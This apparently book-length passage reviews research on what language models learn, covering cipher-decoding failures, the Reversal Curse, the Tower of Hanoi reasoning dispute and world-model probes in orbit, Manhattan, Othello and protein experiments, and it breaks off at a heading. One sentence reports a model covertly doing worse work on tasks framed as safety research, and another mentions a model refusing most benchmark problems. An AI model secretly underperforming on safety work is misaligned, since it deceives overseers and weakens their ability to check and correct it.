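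In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how language models answer factual questions with how they reason. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on factual answers and on simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. The top-ranked documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but hardly ever the answer to a mathematical one. The same documents tended to influence answers to different mathematical questions of the same type, and many of them showed how to carry out the procedure, in a formula or in computer code.

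If this is right, the models answered the mathematical questions using something general they had learned from examples of the method, rather than recalling memorized answers. That would help explain how a model can be unreliable about obscure facts and still solve a problem nobody has written down before.

The method has known errors, however. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would lower the loss, and that one document moves the parameters only slightly. Developers usually stop well before that point. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with the results of retraining them. The estimates more closely match how the finished network would change if someone adjusted it for the document while keeping its other predictions about the same. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a small part of the training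 text, so they could have missed an important document. Their comparison between facts and reasoning deserves more confidence than the rank of any single document. Kandpal's approach of removing documents and retraining provides stronger evidence where it is feasible, as do the experiments that filtered particular constructions out of a model's training text.

### Saved copies from training

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The Pythia models, which Oh and colleagues followed in their study of reading times, come with 154 checkpoints each and were all trained on the same text in the same order. Stella Biderman and colleagues, who released the models in 2023, tested whether a model's accuracy on a question was linked to how often the question's terms appeared in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the link appeared only after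 about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. It was mostly absent in smaller models. Studying only the finished models would not have shown that the link develops partway through training.

Language models usually learn simple statistics before more complicated ones. Chang and Bergen found that models first predict common words regardless of context, then make predictions like those of a table of word pairs, and only later use longer stretches of text. Early in training, a language model thus behaves somewhat like the counting models that Chomsky argued against in the 1950s, though it later learns to do things they could never do.

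Checkpoints can also show when a model learns grammar. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words, and tracked its attention heads during training. Within a short period, some heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and scores on BLiMP's minimal pairs jumped soon afterwards. This order suggests, but does not prove, that the links made the grammatical improvement possible, so the team trained the model again with a penalty that discouraged them. Its grammar scores were lower.

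That experiment goes further than Norvig's proposal. The researchers watched the network learn, guessed what was responsible for its grammar, and tested the guess by interfering with the training. The links also resemble relations between words that linguists had described long before, although nobody had given the network those relations.

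## What failures reveal, and when they mislead

Norvig also proposed finding out where large models fail as a way to understand them. Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers, because two systems that work differently look alike when both are right, but they tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose a model decodes 32% of a set of coded messages. It might know the rule and make random mistakes, or it might be partly guessing what each message is likely to say. The average score fits both explanations. But random mistakes should be about equally common on ordinary and strange messages, while guessing should work much better on the ordinary ones. If half the messages are ordinary and the model decodes 51% of those and 13% of the strange ones, the average is still 32%, but random mistakes no longer explain the results.

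### Predicting mistakes from the training task

Those two scores are GPT-4's, from an experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) The paper argues that researchers should predict a system's mistakes from the problem that shaped it, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which are related but depend less on buried food.

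What mainly shaped GPT-4 was predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that it would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Their argument uses the same form of Bayes' rule as IBM's translation system. The model looks for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first term should be zero for every other message, and the second term shouldn't matter. But a trained network's estimates are never exact, so some wrong messages get a small probability, and the second term then favours whichever of them sounds most like normal English.

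A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People often use this shift to hide spoilers in online forums. A shift of 12 is no more complicated, but it is over 100 times rarer on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

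To vary the likelihood of the answer, the team started with 100 news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows how often GPT-4 was right on the most and least likely sentences.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
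|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each *a*, *an* or *the* with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The wrong answers also fit the prediction. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one message contained a sentence about people's names that "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter in the cipher (*punagrq* against *punatrq*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cipher text favoured *chanted* by 20 to 1 in the model's estimate, but *changed* was 200 times as probable in that sentence. Multiplying the two ratios favours *changed* by 10 to 1. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into Hamlet's "To be or not to be", as if it had extracted almost nothing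 from the cipher and fallen back on familiar text.

GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts on the web, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. A program that moves each letter back n places would work equally well for every n. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method.

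McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the probability of the *input* would have a weaker effect, and for most tasks it had little or none. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name, so the answer has to have appeared in the training data. They ruled out an alternative explanation, that models lack information about the letters in words because they process words in pieces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly.

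This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply applying the rule for the cipher. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 differs from people, since a tired proofreader might also read *chanted* as *changed*. The results for different shifts seem less human, because someone who can decode a shift of 13 by counting back through the alphabet can decode a shift of 12 the same way.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others. Ladyman and Nefdt overstate this finding when they describe the paper as arguing that next-word prediction *prevents* models from counting words or reversing lists. McCoy and colleagues explicitly deny this, and GPT-4 did reverse 97% of the lists with likely answers. Their comparison only required treating both conditions alike, so they could use the simplest prompts. To show that a model can't do something, they would have needed to try the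 best prompts available.

### Newer models

Developers now train many models to reason in writing before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

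Most of the differences between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, though it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter task. When the team made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. So a test can become too easy to reveal a bias that is still there.

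Models sometimes favour likely text over the correct answer even when they write out the steps. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be *rakibo*. GPT-4o replaced a meaningless string with an English word that begins with the same two letters. In *CipherBank* (2025), every model, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors decoding names under two of the ciphers, perhaps because names are hard to guess from context.

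*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5. Researchers asked it for the results of small programs written in either a standard notation or a counterintuitive one, and ran each program on all 1,681 pairs of whole numbers from −20 to 20. GPT-5 used more tokens on the counterintuitive notation but was still less accurate, and letting it write more didn't solve the problem.

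GPT-4's results of 51% and 13% are now out of date, but familiarity still affected the results of a much stronger model. The cipher test would be worth repeating on the best models of late 2026, with messages long enough to produce some errors.

### Facts learned in one direction

Another way to look for shortcuts is to alter a question that a model can answer. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

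This could just mean that the internet contains more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a made-up name and B was a description. The models learned to give the description after the name, but when they were given the description, they rated the right name no more probable than a random one.

Next-word training explains this fairly well. Training on "A is B" adjusts a model to predict B after A, but doesn't require it to predict A after B. This explanation also fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that documents with the key phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence on an answer.

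The result still seems to describe correctly how this kind of training stores facts, but the 2023 percentages don't describe current chatbots. Training text that states a fact both ways avoids the problem, and so does a web search. Even the original models could reverse a fact if the sentence was in the prompt, so they could do the logic but failed to recall the fact in the reverse direction.

### The Illusion of Thinking

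In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, started a much louder argument about failure. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

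The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning doesn't generalise beyond a certain complexity.

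Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. At about ten word-pieces per move, a solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 word-pieces and one for 13 takes about 82,000, but the models could write only 64,000. The River Crossing test was worse, because some of its puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), n pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k ≥ 4 or n ≤ 2k − 1. The Apple team had used three seats for six or more pairs, so models got zero on puzzles that could not be solved. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

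The Decoder reported that Lawsen had Claude write most of his reply and later said he had meant it as a joke. The reply contained mistakes, but the impossible puzzles were a real error in Apple's test. The objection about length is weaker because, as Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the models already failed with eight discs, whose 255 moves fit easily within the limit.

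A partial reproduction in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* suggests a mundane reason why the amount of reasoning fell on larger puzzles. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that listing the moves took too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list without working through the moves.

In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also gave evidence that length wasn't the main problem. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, long before the models could have reached their output limit. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

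Could a small, steady error rate explain the collapse? If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Discs | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 1,023 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |

An all-or-nothing score can turn a steady error rate into a sudden collapse, just as Schaeffer and colleagues argued that it can turn steady improvement into a sudden gain. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a steady error rate. At a steady rate, a model whose first error comes at around move 40 on average would get about 97.5% of moves right and solve five discs less than half the time. Claude solved five discs almost perfectly. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The size of the puzzle therefore seems to have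 affected how well the model carried out each step, or whether it tried to.

The Apple team found that early-2025 models couldn't reliably carry out long procedures in writing, which is a real weakness but a much narrower one than an illusion of thinking. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* says that its author would almost certainly make a mistake in 1,023 moves and would write a program instead. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can get it without software. Both positions are reasonable. A system should have its tools when the test is whether it can solve problems, but not when the test is what the network can do step by step. In that second case, the people it's compared with should also have to write out all 255 moves.

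### Failure without inability

A prompt's wording alone can make a large difference to a model's score. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models had to find the smallest set of features that was enough to account for a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 found exactly the right set 58% of the time, and Google's Flash-Lite 16%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to remove any feature the decision didn't depend on raised Haiku's score to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%. Neither model had further training, so both must already have been able to solve many of the problems they had failed.

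Claude Sonnet 5, which should have been stronger than Haiku, scored only 50%. In 55 of its 120 attempts, it twice replied in prose when the test required a machine-readable format, so the test program gave it zero. It got about 60 of the other 65 right. Those may have been easier, so its real accuracy may be below 92%, but the 50% score reflects format-following as well as reasoning. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the problems and got all 21 of the others right. Those 21 were easier than average, and Haiku and Sonnet both scored 76% on them.

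A model can also contain information that it fails to use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six models on counting, and used a separate readout to recover the count from the model. In three of the six, the readout recovered the exact number more often than the model stated it. Futrell and Mahowald had suggested looking inside a network for this kind of difference between competence and performance. Even letting a model reason in writing isn't always the fairest test. Doing so raised the number of items the models could count by 64% in one and 113% in another, made no difference in two, and lowered it by 40% in one that kept recounting until it ran out of room.

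A model's behavior can also lower its score. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work, without disclosing it, when the task was framed as safety research.

### How quickly failures expire

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%, which looked like clear evidence of a gap between human and machine reasoning. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

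A reader who saw only the standard score might have concluded that the model couldn't solve nearly a third of the test. The model solved all of it with a different setup, so a model's failure can disappear without the model being changed.

Futrell and Mahowald call the mistake of treating today's limitations as permanent the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". Critics of using language models in linguistics often point out, correctly, that most of the research uses written English, that the models don't interact with anyone as children do, or that they do badly in languages such as Icelandic. Futrell and Mahowald agree with many of these criticisms but see them as reasons to build and study other models.

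Their historical example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in the 1980s to learn English past tenses. It represented a word as an unordered collection of Wickelphones, each of which is a sound together with its neighbours. Using letters in place of sounds, *banana* contains *ban*, *ana* and *nan*, plus a marked beginning and end. The invented word *bananana* contains the same pieces, so the network couldn't tell the two apart. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince spent much of a famous critique on problems with Wickelphones. Futrell and Mahowald accept the criticism, but it applied to one way of representing words, which later networks dropped while keeping the general approach.

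Marvin Minsky, who sat on that panel with Chomsky, showed with Seymour Papert in the late 1960s that a network with a single layer can't compute "one or the other but not both". The proof is still correct, but networks with more layers can compute this easily. Proofs of this kind apply only to the type of system they describe, as Chomsky's argument against word tables did.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every failure will go away. If a defender of language models can always answer that the next model will succeed, no failure can count against the models. Futrell and Mahowald avoid this by accepting that it would be informative if models could not learn some structures from as much language as a child hears. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* suggests that a critic who believes in a lasting limit should provide either a proof that applies to the systems in use or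 a strong trend across many tests, not just a few puzzles that current models fail. The critic should also give a reason to expect the limit to survive researchers' attempts to remove it.

### Rules for learning from failure

A failure is better evidence if someone predicted it before running the test. Researchers who try many variations on a question will usually find one that a model does badly on. If each of 20 variations has a 5% chance of producing an impressive difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. McCoy and colleagues' cipher results are more convincing than most collections of strange chatbot answers because a stated hypothesis predicted both the effect and where it would be small.

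The failure also has to be one that people don't share before it counts as evidence that the model differs from them. Researchers should give people the same instructions, examples and scoring as the model, and comparable time and tools. A person with a pencil is a fair match for a model that can write out its reasoning, but not for one that has to answer immediately. Researchers should also compare the types of mistake, because people and a model can both get 60% of the answers right but on different questions, in which case their methods differ even though their scores are equal.

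Researchers should try several formats before attributing a failure to the model's abilities. They can reword the instructions, accept answers in prose, allow more or less reasoning, and run the test with and without tools. They should also read the answers to separate refusals and formatting errors from wrong solutions, and check that every problem has a solution. A failure that appears in only one format is mostly evidence about that format. If the failure persists in all of them and people don't share it, it lowers the probability that the model works as people do. Researchers need to repeat the test on a different model before drawing the same conclusion about that model.

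## Tests where the true rule is known

Researchers can train a network on data they generated from a known rule, such as the law of gravity or the rules of a board game, and check whether the network has found that rule. They can't check a language model this way, because nobody can look up the rules in an English speaker's head. A known rule allows a direct test of the inference from success to a correct model. If networks often predict well without finding the rule, P(S | not M) is high, at least for tasks like these.

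*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a game of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. It would score very well on next-move prediction even though it contains no information about the board.

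### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

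They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word. The transformer's mean squared error one step ahead on new solar systems was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that just repeated the planet's last position.

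To find out what the transformer had learned, the team used an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples of something new:

1. List the quantities that matter under the true rule. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.
2. Invent a new quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
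3. Train the network a little further on those examples, then record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples.
5. Compare the predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

Many functions fit a hundred examples, so the network's predictions for other orbits depend on its inductive bias. If it works with Newton's quantities, it should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states. But the transformer often made different predictions for orbits with very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits with very different ones.

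The team also trained the transformer further to predict the force on a planet. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
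| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, r. When an oracle given the true state made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The transformer's predictions probably followed no simple formula, and the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample, so the table does not show five laws that the transformer had learned. Vafa and colleagues call the samples galaxies, but each was a random draw of 1,000 predictions from the same test set. If the transformer had consistently used one wrong law, the search should have found much the same formula each time. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no model could work out the mass from the path, which is a problem with the test. To allow for this, the team included two true forces from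 each test system in the training. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/e^r.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) explain much of the failure. They found that the released transformer had only roughly learned which of the 7,000 bins were close together. Each bin starts out as an unrelated symbol, and a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances. The researchers therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the transformers could use.

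Newton's law needs only two. If GM is the sun's pull and Δt is a short time step, then

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × (Δt)²

Liu and colleagues' simulations use GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. With these values, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that is now at (1, 0) was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step earlier. The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as its next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

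When a transformer was limited to two positions, a linear readout of its internal numbers explained 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the shape of the ellipse. With 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for force and 99.8% for the ellipse. The transformer with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the better predictor was closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's force law. Kepler's ellipses are correct for these orbits, but they would stop working if another star passed nearby, which is the kind of new condition Cox had warned Breiman about.

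The two-position result is less impressive than it looks. All the suns had the same pull, so the transformer never had to learn how force depends on mass. Rearranging the formula also gives the force from three successive positions, so a transformer that has the last two and correctly predicts the next already has the positions needed to calculate the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, argue that before researchers credit a network with a "world model", an internal representation of the situation behind its data, they should check that the representation isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

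### A map of Manhattan

The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. On new pairs of start and end points, between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

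If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there. The researchers tested whether the transformers' outputs reflected this. They also added detours by sometimes replacing a transformer's turn with a random legal one. The last three columns give the percentage of routes that were valid when each turn had a 1%, 10% or 75% chance of a detour.

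| Training routes | Valid without detours | Score for recognising the same place | 1% detours | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 10 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 96 | 5 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The team also drew the map that each transformer's routes implied. Even the map from the transformer trained on random walks had streets pointing in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the transformer's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

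Closing a few roads would have revealed the problem with the shortest-path model. A company that tested it only on ordinary trips would have seen 99% valid routes and might reasonably have concluded that the model had learned Manhattan's street map. The random-walk model had an incoherent map, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. So an incoherent map doesn't reliably predict how well a model will cope with a particular change.

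The comparison between training routes is also confounded, because the random-walk model had about 39 times as much training data and about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model. A model trained only on shortest paths has also never had to recover from a wrong turn, so some of its failures may come from poor replanning rather than a poor map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reduced this problem by choosing test trips that didn't require planning further ahead than the training trips did. It also found that adding layers to a transformer improved its performance substantially, while making the layers wider hardly helped.

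### Changing the board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

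To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. A transformer trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random parameters. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers carried out a causal intervention. They adjusted the internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, though the input list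 of moves was the same.

That probe was a small neural network itself. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. The researchers could then change a disc by adding a multiple of a single list of numbers, d, to the network's internal state x:

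new x = x + αd

They counted an error whenever the network predicted an illegal move or missed a legal one. Over 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, and the edit reduced this to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard later found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that seven different language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board.

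These experiments are the best evidence in this section for Norvig's side. The network was trained only to predict sequences, yet it developed a representation of the process that produced them and used it. An experimenter could correctly predict the effect of nearly every edit to the inner board.

Later work showed that the inner board was only part of how the network chose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the inner board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both methods. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that describes the network's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb. Such rules can still produce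 a board, though less elegantly than following the game move by move.

Vafa and colleagues' own criticism is more serious. They applied the inductive-bias probe to Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and training networks further on 100 examples. They measured two things:

respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

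Both measures are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the Othello-trained model any more likely to use the board when it learned something new from a few examples. It tended to treat boards with different discs alike if they allowed the same next moves, which are all a network needs to know to predict the next legal move.

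But the same paper has results that point the other way. When the researchers trained networks to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board, the network already trained on Othello got 95.6% right and the one without that training got 75.4%. What the first network had learned about the board was therefore useful for at least some new tasks.

The training games mattered too. In the taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello networks, one from Li and colleagues trained on random games and another trained on championship games. With detours, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the other failed immediately. The championship collection was far smaller, which may partly explain the difference. But in both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned more of the underlying structure from random sequences than from purposeful ones. People also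 write with a purpose, so even a large body of text may omit the cases that would show a rule most clearly.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that networks learn for sums like this one.

The Clock method turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

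The Pizza method finds the midpoint of the straight line between 8 and 6 on the clock face. From the centre, that point is towards 7 o'clock, or 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 2 o'clock.

The Pizza method fails on some sums that the Clock method can do. For 10 + 4, the Clock method adds 300° and 120° and gets 2 as before. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, and the Pizza method gets no answer. The networks in the experiments could avoid this because they used an odd number of hours, such as 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite. They also often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how much it used attention.

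With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 sums. Someone could check them all, find no mistakes, and still not know which method the network used. A person who adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then subtracts 12 is using a third method.

Whether the two networks differ also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. So someone who claims that a network works "the way people do" needs to say at what level of description, as Resnik argued with the Fibonacci numbers.

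### Proteins and the laws of physics

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket, called a binding site, in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the position of a smaller molecule at the same time. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Nobody has a simple formula for the shape and position, but chemists know some constraints on them. For example, two atoms can't occupy the same space, and charges of the same sign repel each other.

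Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models by wrecking a binding site. They started with a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways and ran physics simulations to estimate how often the ATP would remain bound:

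| Replacement | Purpose | Bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison | 61% |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Remove the parts that hold ATP | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | Fill the pocket | 0% |
| Amino acids with contrasting properties | Change the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0% |

All four models kept the ATP in place after the glycine replacement. The simulations suggest that ATP could still bind there fairly often, so this result is weaker evidence that the models get the physics wrong than it is often taken to be. The other two tests are better evidence of that. With the pocket full of phenylalanine, two of the models still put the ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

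The team then repeated the three replacements on 285 protein–molecule pairs with AlphaFold 3. With each replacement, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The models did respond to some other changes. When the researchers altered glucose to stop it from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding pocket.

Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Most of these models search databases for related proteins and use what they find as input. Changing a few amino acids may not change the search results, so the model receives much the same information. Relying on related proteins is sensible for natural proteins, because related proteins usually bind the same molecules in the same places. It becomes unreliable when someone designs a protein unlike anything in nature, just as the shortest-path model became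 unreliable after a detour.

Other researchers have since found similar limits. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy closely follows how similar a test case is to the training data. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that, on average, up to 40% of a protein's amino acids can be changed before AlphaFold 3 predicts a meaningfully different fold. *BoltzOmics* reports results more favourable to the models. It tested how well a newer model, Boltz-2, predicts the effects of mutations on drug binding in four proteins. Boltz-2 often ranked pairs of interactions correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

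Developers are also adding physics by hand. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes how Boltz models can apply simple physical forces while they generate a structure. *ProTEUS* (2026) has a separate step that corrects impossible geometry after the network has made its prediction. Such corrections should reduce overlaps between atoms, but a molecule can fit into a pocket without binding to it. The corrections also make success weaker evidence that the network has learned physics, since people supplied some of it.

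### When to look inside, and how

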